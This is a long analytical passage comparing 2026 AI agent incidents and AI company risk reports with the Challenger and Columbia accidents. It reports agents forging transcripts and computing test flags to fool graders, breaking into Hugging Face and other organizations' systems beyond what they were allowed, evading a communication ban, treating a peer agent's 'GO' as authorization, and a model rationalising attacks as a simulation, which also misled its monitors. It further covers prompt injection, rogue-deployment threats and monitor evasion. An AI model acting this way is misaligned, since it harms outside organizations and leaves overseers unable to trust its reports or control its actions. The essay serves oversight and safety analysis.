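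The attack also moved much faster than people normally review things. Agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. NASA had 16 days to examine the foam strike on Columbia, and usually had weeks between shuttle flights. A weekly review would have been too slow to stop the attack once it had begun, though it could have caught the message board in late May or June.

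The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts and far too little time to read them, so they gave much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents." The independent check on OpenAI's agents therefore relied partly on other AI agents, whose mistakes the investigators would also have struggled to find by hand. OpenAI supplied the data. It invited the team back twice, the second time to provide a more complete set of transcripts after METR had pointed out gaps. Even then, a small part of the relevant activity was missing.

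Some of the transcripts were also partly false. Agents worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and METR found small-scale instances of this in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to deceive the automated grader, which they thought would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers.

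OpenAI also said that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, but OpenAI and METR may have been describing different copies of the record. If so, an overseer would need to know which copy the agents could alter.

The test scores were no more reliable than the transcripts. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent had to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it had broken into a program. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They kept attacking other systems because they expected the grader to reject calculated flags, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how flags were obtained. Someone who saw only the scores therefore could not have told a cheating agent from one that had solved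 the task.

The tasks that models had previously failed offered a better clue. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among those 198. A pass on any of them would have been a good reason to read the transcript.

### The transcripts Anthropic missed

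Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its own records for similar incidents. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but someone had set up the tests incorrectly and left the connection open. To disclose the cases quickly, Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts.

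Anthropic's search missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access. The company found them in August because it had to give METR complete records for an independent investigation. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search might make it seem. A search that caught only 47 percent of serious incidents would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding all four, so the result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with missing about half of such incidents. Anthropic also already knew what these four looked like. All came from tests built by the same partner company, and an incident that arose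 another way might be harder to recognize.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed too. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed that the real targets it attacked were part of a simulation. The main evidence was that Claude had repeatedly written this in its chain of thought, so Anthropic had accepted Claude's own account of why it acted.

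Researchers then tested that account. They restarted models from points in the original transcripts, changed the evidence, and observed what the models did. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When the researchers made it clearer that its environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and said it should not have made such strong claims in July.

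Anthropic ran several kinds of monitor on the old transcripts. Its new monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behavior. Another new set, which checks chains of thought afterward for sabotage and extreme recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that it was in a simulation misled those monitors too. More monitors of this kind would not give an overseer independent evidence if the same argument could mislead them all.

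Anthropic did not consider these new kinds of failure, because it had reported milder forms of both the biased reasoning and the recklessness in earlier models. This slightly resembles how NASA used the label "in-family" to close foam problems. But Anthropic said the incidents had changed its view of how much harm these known failures could do, and it added tests for them.

### Warnings from outside

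The security researcher Johann Rehberger had applied Vaughan's phrase to AI months before any of this became public. Willison (2025) quotes his argument at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger wrote that language models don't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker hides instructions in the text they read, a technique called prompt injection. Companies still let models take consequential actions based on such text. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and people reduce or skip human oversight because "it worked last time." Companies then mistake the absence of a successful attack for proof of good security.

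This is the same weak argument from success that Feynman found in NASA's reviews, and it is closer to Vaughan's idea than most of what happened at OpenAI in July. But Rehberger was describing what he saw across an industry, and he did not measure how far any company had reduced its oversight or show why it had done so.

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents trusted unreliable text in much the way Rehberger described, although no outside attacker was involved. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization. Other agents recognized the activity as hacking and declined to take part. Some objected on the message board, where an overseer reading it would have found a fairly clear description of the problem.

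OpenAI had also taken part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which gave a more specific warning. Researchers assessed whether the most capable agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The researchers concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it highly resistant to shutdown. They expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months. The assessment period ended on 16 March, eight weeks before the first note on OpenAI's message board.

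The July events only partly fit that description, because OpenAI had launched the agents, although it did not know what they were doing together. The warning was also general, like the one the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team gave NASA in 1999. Knowing that agents might escape human control somewhere in a company doesn't help an on-call engineer decide what to do about one suspicious scan.

METR was open about its dependence on the companies it assessed. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public being told. They could also remove non-public information, and METR disclosed a removal only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stood by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final text. But like the FAA with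 Boeing, it got much of its information from the organizations it was checking.

### The case for treating this as a security failure

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have long argued that AI should be treated as a normal technology, with specific risks that call for specific defenses. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they describe the 2026 incidents primarily as a security problem. They argue that OpenAI did not adequately protect itself against its own agents and that known control methods would have prevented the break-in, but they accept that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they expect extra spending on control to do more good than extra spending on changing how models behave.

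If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, "normalization" may be the wrong word for much of the case, because a company can't drift away from a precaution it never took. This reading fits the weak sandbox better than the decision to keep going, because OpenAI did have a standard for what the agents could do. It had not allowed them to communicate or use the internet, and its staff saw them do both. Stronger barriers would probably have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but weak barriers don't explain why the observations in May and June led to so little. Kapoor and Narayanan partly address this by calling for organizational changes so that companies use the tools they have.

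They also say the incidents convinced them that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They are somewhat encouraged that the agents were bad at hiding their tracks and that the behavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. The public also reacted strongly. On 30 September, METR's president testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

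OpenAI's agents left plenty of evidence, including tens of thousands of messages and the crash of a service they all depended on, but Hugging Face was the first to detect the break-in. Kapoor and Narayanan note that by mid-September, details of other cases at OpenAI had come out, including one in which agents used an old wiki to get around a ban on communicating. Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed in the company's own records from January until August.

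## Whether the evidence in AI risk reports is getting weaker

In October 2025 Anthropic began publishing reports on the chance that its models would contribute to a catastrophe. The Rogers Commission learned how far NASA's standard had moved by reading the flight briefing papers in order, and we can read Anthropic's reports the same way.

All the reports cover misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic is most concerned about "sabotage", in which a model with access to an organization's systems tampers with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model that helps with safety research could falsify the results.

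### Three reports in ten months

Anthropic wrote the first report as practice. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling more capable models, would require a full written argument about misalignment once a model passed a certain level of skill at AI research. Claude Opus 4 had not passed that level, so nothing depended on the result. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they avoided the name "safety case" because they were describing the existing risk, without arguing that it met a level chosen in advance. Haddon-Cave had wanted to rename safety cases for a similar reason. However, a report that only describes the risk sets no level at which the risk would be unacceptable.

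Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of 11 February 2026 covered Claude Opus 4.6. The company revised it in March after comments from METR, the research organization that investigated the Hugging Face agents. A company-wide *Risk Report* (2026), also dated February, contained much of the same argument and rated four kinds of catastrophic risk. The next company-wide *Risk Report* (2026), for August, covered models up to 15 July. METR was the outside reviewer each time.

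| | October 2025 | February–March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" |
| Risk from misalignment | Very low, not negligible | Very low, not negligible | Low |
| Evidence of limited research ability | Clear errors on long tasks | A survey of 16 staff, after most tests became too easy | Best task-based tests also too easy |
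| What the outside reviewer saw | Full report, internal documents, interviews | Full report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal report in October, much more data in November |
| Withheld from the public | Technical details, mostly about training | Five passages, mostly trade secrets | Examples relevant to monitoring, and much of the November evidence |
| Threshold for AI research skill | Not passed | Not passed, but in a "gray zone" | Changed, with an early warning level perhaps passed |

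An internal Anthropic team that tests the company's safety arguments also reviewed the first two reports. The August report includes a review by Claude itself.

The rating for misalignment rose in August, and the rating for automated research seems to have risen too. The risk from automated research is that AI speeds up science so much that it upsets the balance of power or produces further risks. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) said this rating stayed at "low", but Anthropic's February table had put it at "very low". The mistake is understandable, because the February summary called all four risks "low". The pilot report said its writers could not agree on a precise probability. Without numbers, an outsider can't test whether a risk should be rated "low" or "very low".

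### Tests that no longer set a limit

In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) relied on four things: Opus 4's limited abilities, its apparent lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and some incomplete monitoring and security. The company wrote that substantially weakening any one of these could substantially increase the risk. Of the four, the limits on ability have weakened most visibly.

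Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. It was also bad at hiding what it was doing. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an innocent task while secretly completing a harmful one. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning, it could not stop itself from mentioning the secret task. Opus 4.6 completed the secret task undetected 18 percent of the time. (Anthropic later told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments had flaws and that the true figure was probably lower.)

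Anthropic reported in February that Opus 4.6 had "saturated" most of the company's automated tests of research ability, meaning that it scored too high for the tests to show that it fell short. In one test, the model had to speed up a piece of code. Anthropic had set a threshold of a 300-fold speedup, which it considered equal to 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with a special software setup.

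Anthropic therefore based its judgment mainly on a survey, in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that five of the 16 had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. Three had originally said such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. The five may have misunderstood the question, but METR thought the follow-up might also have put pressure on them.

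Anthropic openly called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It had also promised to write a sabotage report, to the stricter standard, for every new frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to depend on such judgments. That rule is sensible, but the stricter standard is only useful if it changes what the company does. NASA also gave the booster joint a stricter rating in 1982 and then carried on much as before.

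The wording of one claim changed along with the tests. In October 2025 Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was "not capable of reliably hiding its reasoning" on complex tasks. In February it claimed that Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding dangerous goals from its tests. In August it claimed that models were "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The three claims don't cover exactly the same abilities, but each is weaker than the one before.

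Outside testers had the same difficulty. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests during ten working days of access. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

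As the models became too capable for the tests, the reports relied more on judgment and company statements. This didn't require anyone to relax a standard, but the effect on an overseer is similar to what it would be if someone had, because a conclusion that once depended on direct tests now depends on trusting those judgments and statements.

### Last year's model as evidence for this year's

In February Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it resembled its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and ability. The company reasoned that people had used its previous models so widely, including for important work, that they would probably have noticed any such goals in those models.

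Anthropic's argument from earlier models resembles the argument from past flights that Feynman criticized at NASA. Its baseline also moves, because each new model is compared with a recent one. But Anthropic was much more careful than NASA's reviewers had been. It wrote that nobody could use the argument to show that all future models would be safe. The argument applied only if the two models were trained similarly, the earlier one was not dramatically less capable, and close observation had found no significant warning signs. Anthropic also acknowledged that a model might behave well for months to avoid detection, but thought this very unlikely at the current level of ability.

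A clean record becomes weaker evidence as models get better at concealment. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that a model with such goals would reveal them during wide use 80 percent of the time. If nobody sees a warning sign, the chance of dangerous goals falls to about 2 percent. If such a model would reveal its goals only 10 percent of the time, the same record lowers the chance only to about 9 percent.

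The record was also less clean than it looked. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that the January incident the company had missed until August involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had published its reassuring report on that model without knowing that an earlier version had broken into another organization's systems a few weeks before. The incident shows that Anthropic knew of no warning signs partly because of where it had looked, as with the two foam losses that nobody had spotted in NASA's pictures. It does not prove that the model had dangerous goals, because its instructions said it was in a simulation.

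METR doubted the comparison between the two models for a different reason. It concluded that they differed too much for Opus 4.5's behavior to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6, based on private information about the changes in training and on its own tests. METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though its methods for detecting cheating were not identical. It wanted experimental evidence that changes of this size leave a model's goals much the same.

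Yet METR also relied on past success. It wrote in the same review that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This record is reasonable evidence about the model's abilities, because many users would have been eager to show off a dramatic new skill, but it is much weaker evidence about goals that a model might conceal.

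Anthropic's August report still included the argument from earlier models, alongside evidence from training processes that the company had designed to be adversarial. One limitation listed in the report is that a model's abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If that happened, experience with the previous model would be a poor guide to the new one.

### Why METR kept agreeing

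METR accepted Anthropic's risk rating in all five of its main reviews, but its opinion of the evidence varied.

| Review | Subject | Accepted the rating? | Opinion of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 | Yes | Rigorous enough overall |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Yes | Several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research, Opus 4.6 | Yes | Inadequate |
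| October 2026 | Misalignment, models to July | Yes, as a best guess | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently |
| November 2026 | Automated research, models to July | Yes | Early warning threshold plausibly passed |

METR's main disagreement in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was that Opus 4 might do some misaligned reasoning without writing it down. By March, METR was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because models can often tell when they are being tested and might then behave differently.

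In a harsher review in May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's rating if it had seen only the company's evidence on automated research. It accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

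In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good behavior, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Limited ability is a precarious basis for assurance, because models are becoming more capable and the tests for dangerous abilities are becoming less informative.

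Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had changed that part of its policy since February, so the earlier and later reports do not use the same threshold.

METR's agreement at every stage could mean that the risk was low each time and that METR kept finding better reasons to think so. It could also mean that accepting one report made it easier to accept the next, as happened when NASA's reviewers kept accepting burned O-rings. The criticism in METR's reviews makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. METR may also have become stricter with practice, which would account for some of the apparent decline in the evidence.

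### What readers could not see

Redactions mattered little in the early reports. METR judged the pilot's redactions justified on balance. It thought publishing the five redacted passages of the Opus 4.6 report would not have significantly improved public understanding, although Anthropic could easily have released part of one.

By November, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, since details of how to automate AI research could themselves increase the danger. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

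The redactions partly reflect METR's better access, because a reviewer who sees more secrets has more to leave out. But they make the assessment much harder to check. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret it. Outsiders can't judge how METR weighed this evidence because they haven't seen it.

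METR's October review is a smaller example of the problem. METR had the internal version of the August report, and examples missing from the public version led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### The case for normalization

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that four mechanisms behind the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes are already present in the AI industry. The first is production pressure, which comes from competition among companies and between the United States and China. The second is false assurance from success, which comes from good test scores and uneventful releases. The third is structural secrecy, which arises because safety teams and the people who decide on releases work in separate parts of a company.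 The fourth is weak independent oversight, because companies write, conduct and enforce their own safety tests.

Anthropic's reliance on earlier models fits the second mechanism well. Barkett and colleagues say each harmless generation of AI systems raises the level of risk that people implicitly accept from the next. They want companies to treat past releases as "precedent rather than proof" and to produce new safety evidence for every generation.

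Their evidence for the other mechanisms is less direct. It includes the public departures of safety researchers and the Hugging Face incident, but they have nothing like the NASA documents that Vaughan used. They note that such records are what "intact organizations withhold". They also acknowledge that their cases can't show how often these mechanisms lead to failure, because they chose three disasters and no comparable organizations that avoided one. Their claim that the burden of proof in AI has shifted just as it did at NASA is too strong. In its reports, Anthropic takes on at least some of the burden, since it argues that the risk is low instead of asking critics to prove that it is high.

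Leading AI companies have also weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models approached dangerous limits, according to Forkast's report on an expert panel that graded the industry's safety practices. Panelists complained of "moving goalposts". In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the statement's organizers cited this decision as one of their reasons.

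If a developer has committed to pausing, a high risk rating has a definite consequence. Without that commitment, people have to decide what to do after seeing the rating, when they would lose the most by stopping. Anthropic argued in February that its continued work passed a cost-benefit test, because remaining a leading developer let it make safety practices workable and inform the public about AI. It also distinguished the risk its models add, given the models other companies have, from the risk there would be if the whole industry behaved as it did. If Anthropic measured only the added risk, its standard could change with the industry's behavior, so its promise to assess both is a useful safeguard.

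A dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about whether employees can speak freely to outside reviewers. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

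Outsiders can't settle who is right from these statements. A company may have good reasons to discipline people who mishandle confidential material, even when they share it with a safety organization. But whatever OpenAI's motives, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious, and reviewers such as METR depend on staff who will answer awkward questions. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the case had already discouraged open disagreement.

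### Higher ratings and fuller disclosure

The best evidence against normalization is that Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment after six more months without a catastrophe, even though it thought the evidence could still plausibly have supported "very low". NASA's official estimates of the shuttle's risk, by contrast, fell as safe flights accumulated.

Anthropic also disclosed mistakes that outsiders would probably not have found. The most serious involved the filters that stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

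The disclosure is to Anthropic's credit, but it also shows how weak some of the earlier assurance was. The company's February report listed those filters among its protections and rated the risk "very low but not negligible" while the filters were off for many conversations. The Nimrod's safety case similarly relied on a fire suppression system that the aircraft didn't have.

The reports' statements about training models' reasoning have a similar history. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to leave out the harmful parts, which makes its written reasoning less useful as evidence. Anthropic disclosed in the pilot that this grading pressure had probably affected Opus 4, and that staff had misunderstood one another about it until METR asked questions. In February it wrote that it did not directly train models to make their reasoning look any particular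 way. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among the August disclosures that Anthropic had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". If those models included Opus 4.6, the February statement was wrong.

METR's access grew over the same period. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents. METR (2026) reported that the researcher, acting in place of a misbehaving model, got around the monitors with modest effort. It added that if the monitoring had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, it would have exposed the attempt almost immediately, so current models would find it very hard to do the same. An outsider could not have learned this from reports alone.

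### How independent METR is

METR assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic, which removes one conflict of interest. But Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. For the March and October 2026 reviews, Anthropic could also have blocked publication. It did not, and in October it made no redactions.

Private discussions between METR and Anthropic also make the review harder for outsiders to assess. METR's first draft on the pilot raised 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version raised nine minor and three significant ones. Some issues disappeared because Anthropic improved its report, which is what a review should achieve. In March 2026, METR dropped others after Anthropic supplied information that the public could not see. This may have been justified, but readers cannot check.

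METR has dealt with part of this problem. In March it published its reviews of both Anthropic's original report and the revised one, and told readers to rely on the first review. It also said it wanted to end companies' power to veto its reviews. Its November reviews mention only a right to remove non-public information, and METR could disclose when Anthropic used it. METR's formal independence therefore improved while the public saw less of its evidence. Unlike the FAA managers who sided with Boeing against their own specialists, METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence several times.

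### Weaker evidence or accepted deviance

The evidence that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities became weaker between October 2025 and August 2026, and both Anthropic and METR said so. Normalization would also require that people at the company came to see the weaker evidence as good enough. The reports can't establish that, because they contain what the company chose to publish and not what its staff said to one another. In the reports, Anthropic kept describing the weaknesses as weaknesses, whereas NASA had stopped listing burned O-rings as anomalies by late 1985.

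People may recognize that their evidence is thin and continue because they think their competitors would go ahead anyway. That would be closer to the knowing gamble the Rogers Commission suspected at NASA than to the sincere belief Vaughan found there. In that case, penalties or binding limits would be more likely to work.

Three reports are too few to establish a trend. The models, thresholds and scope all changed between them, and a company learning to write such reports will revise its methods for good reasons. Barkett and colleagues propose a test for distinguishing such learning from normalization. The reports also cover only Anthropic, which chose to publish them. When it released its pilot report, Bowman and colleagues knew of no complete document of this kind from any other leading AI developer.

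## Telling harmful drift from learning before an accident

Organizations revise their standards constantly, and most revisions do no harm. An airline may be right to inspect its planes less often when its mechanics keep finding nothing wrong. If "normalization of deviance" applies to any loosened standard that came before an accident, overseers can't use it to identify which current changes are dangerous.

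### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Investigators examined Challenger, Columbia, the Nimrod and the collision over the Potomac because people died. They then looked back for deviations that someone had accepted, and a large organization always has some. NASA accepted a great many shuttle anomalies, and only two of them led to the loss of a shuttle.

To learn whether accepting departures makes accidents more likely, a researcher would also need to study organizations that accepted departures but had no accident, and organizations that had accidents without drift. Few people have studied either. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found consistent signs of normalization in all five industries it covered, including nuclear power, health care and rail. But if the process is that common, an overseer who finds it in a company learns little about whether that company is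 heading for an accident.

The objection also has a weakness, because it classifies revisions as harmful or harmless by whether an accident followed. Suppose a revision raises the yearly chance of a fatal accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. The organization still has about an 82 percent chance of going ten years without one. Some revisions that look harmless probably raised the risk but happened not to be followed by an accident, so counting accidents also misses some harmful drift.

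### What hindsight does to the evidence

In experiments he published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it was. Participants read the same description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of each of four endings. People who did not know the ending gave a British victory about 34 percent, while people who had been told that the British won gave it about 57 percent. Groups told of a different ending gave that ending a higher probability instead. The effect remained even when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending.

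Anyone who reads the O-ring memos after Challenger is in the position of Fischhoff's second group. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette for a related reason. Someone playing Russian roulette realizes that he may be about to die, and NASA's staff did not think of their launches that way. A few days after Columbia broke up, the shuttle program's manager, Ron Dittemore, still believed the old risk assessment. Vaughan recounts that he held up a piece of foam at a press conference and discounted it as a probable cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

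*The Golem at Large* (1998), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, relies heavily on Vaughan's research in its account of Challenger. It argues that the engineers disagreed over ambiguous evidence, and that popular accounts turned this into a story of engineers who knew the truth and managers who ignored it. Collins and Pinch were also unimpressed by Feynman's demonstration at a public hearing, where he chilled a piece of O-ring rubber in iced water and showed that it sprang back slowly. NASA and Thiokol already knew that cold stiffens rubber, and had been arguing about whether the joint would seal anyway.

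A chart of temperature against damage could have removed some of the ambiguity before the launch, although Collins and Pinch are right about what most of the engineers believed. A single test could have done the same for Columbia. In July 2003 investigators fired a piece of foam weighing less than two pounds at a carbon panel from a shuttle's wing, and it knocked out a hole about 16 inches across. NASA could have run that test at any time in the 20 years after the first known loss of foam from the bipod ramp. The investigators did have the advantage of knowing, in hindsight, which of the shuttle's many possible failures to test.

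### Accidents that follow from reasonable beliefs

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, argued in a 2011 article that some accidents, which he called "epistemic accidents", happen because a technical belief is false even though people had good reasons to hold it. His main example is an Aloha Airlines flight in April 1988, when a Boeing 737 lost about 18 feet of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing's engineers had expected a crack in the fuselage to open a small flap and let the air out gently, and their tests supported this. They had not allowed for many tiny cracks joining up along a row of rivets in an old aircraft.

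Engineers can't test every assumption behind a complex machine, so Downer concluded that some accidents caused by false assumptions are bound to happen, however well people run their organizations. If Challenger was one of them, the people who launched it were simply wrong, and there was no drift to find. Vaughan disagrees, arguing that both shuttle losses followed a pattern and might have been prevented.

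Even Downer's example does not fully support his argument. The NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance program for not finding the cracks and the failed bonding around them, and Boeing had been advising airlines about those joints since the 1970s.

A belief can also start out reasonable and become less so. Thiokol's belief that pressure would tighten the booster joint was reasonable until the test of 1977. After that, Thiokol needed a further explanation for each burned ring. The belief that foam could not seriously damage a wing was never tested in a comparable way. So the two ideas can describe different stages of the same history. An accident in 1977 might have counted as epistemic, but by the summer of 1985 Thiokol's own measurements had contradicted too many of its assumptions for that.

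### Warnings that came true and warnings that did not

Some people gave warnings before either shuttle was lost, so their concerns were not a product of hindsight. In a July 1985 memo, Roger Boisjoly wrote that he feared "a catastrophe of the highest order." He thought NASA could lose a flight along with the launch pad. He asked for a team to treat the joint as its first priority, but he did not ask NASA to stop flying in the meantime.

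Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck came closest to forecasting the Columbia accident in their 1990 study for NASA of the risk from the shuttle's heat-shield tiles. They estimated how likely debris was to hit the tiles in each area and how much harm the loss of a tile there would do. They found that about 15 percent of the tiles accounted for about 85 percent of the risk, and that insulation falling from the tank and boosters was a main source of damage. The study identified the right hazard, but it did not cover the carbon panels next to the tiles on the wing, which the foam eventually broke.

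Other warnings were much less specific. In its 1985 report, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel advised NASA not to present the shuttle as operational in the way an airliner is. This advice and the independent team's 1999 warning about relying on past success were both right, but a manager could not have learned from either which part to worry about.

Similar warnings that were not followed by an accident are much harder to count, because nobody investigates a flight that returns safely to find out who objected to it. One is on record because the dispute was public. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery, because foam from small ramps on the tank might hit the orbiter. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the orbiter was damaged, and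 Discovery returned safely.

Even that warning may have had merit. Charles Camarda, an engineer and former astronaut who flew on the first mission after Columbia, writes in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026) that foam from those ramps did come off and narrowly missed the left wing. He says NASA had used simulations to estimate the chance of losing the shuttle that way at about 1 in 100.

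A warning can also be worth acting on even when most warnings like it are wrong. Suppose a program loses 2 of its first 100 flights, and engineers raised serious objections before both of them and before 20 of the 98 safe flights. The objectors were wrong ten times out of eleven, but 9 percent of the flights they objected to were lost, while the other 78 all landed safely. Nobody has the real figures for NASA, and without them neither side can show whether Boisjoly's memo was one of a few serious objections or one of hundreds.

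### The Artemis II heat shield

In 2026 NASA and its critics argued in public about heat shield damage from the Artemis I mission before anyone knew how the next mission, Artemis II, would end for its four astronauts. Artemis I was the first lunar flight of Orion, NASA's capsule for trips to the Moon, and carried no crew. The capsule returned in December 2022 with pieces missing from its heat shield. NASA's inspector general reported damage in more than 100 places and listed the shield among anomalies that posed "significant risks to the safety of the crew" (NASA OIG, 2024).

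The shield is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a resin that chars and wears away as it absorbs heat. The hot resin gives off gas, which carries away much of the heat but has to escape through the charred layer (Marín, 2026, *Artemisa II*). For the Apollo capsules, workers had injected Avcoat by hand into each cell of a honeycomb. NASA changed to molded blocks because they were easier to make and inspect, but the blocks turned out to let less gas through.

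NASA concluded that trapped gas had cracked the Artemis I heat shield. The capsule had made a "skip entry", dipping into the atmosphere, rising and then descending for good. Between the two dips the heating eased, so char formed slowly while gas kept building up beneath it. Ground tests before the flight had not revealed this because they used more intense heating, which produced a char that gas could pass through. After the flight, engineers ran 121 tests and cut about 200 samples from the shield. Their best evidence was that the few areas already known to be permeable had neither cracked nor lost char. A review team under Paul Hill, a former NASA flight director and a member of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, agreed about the cause.

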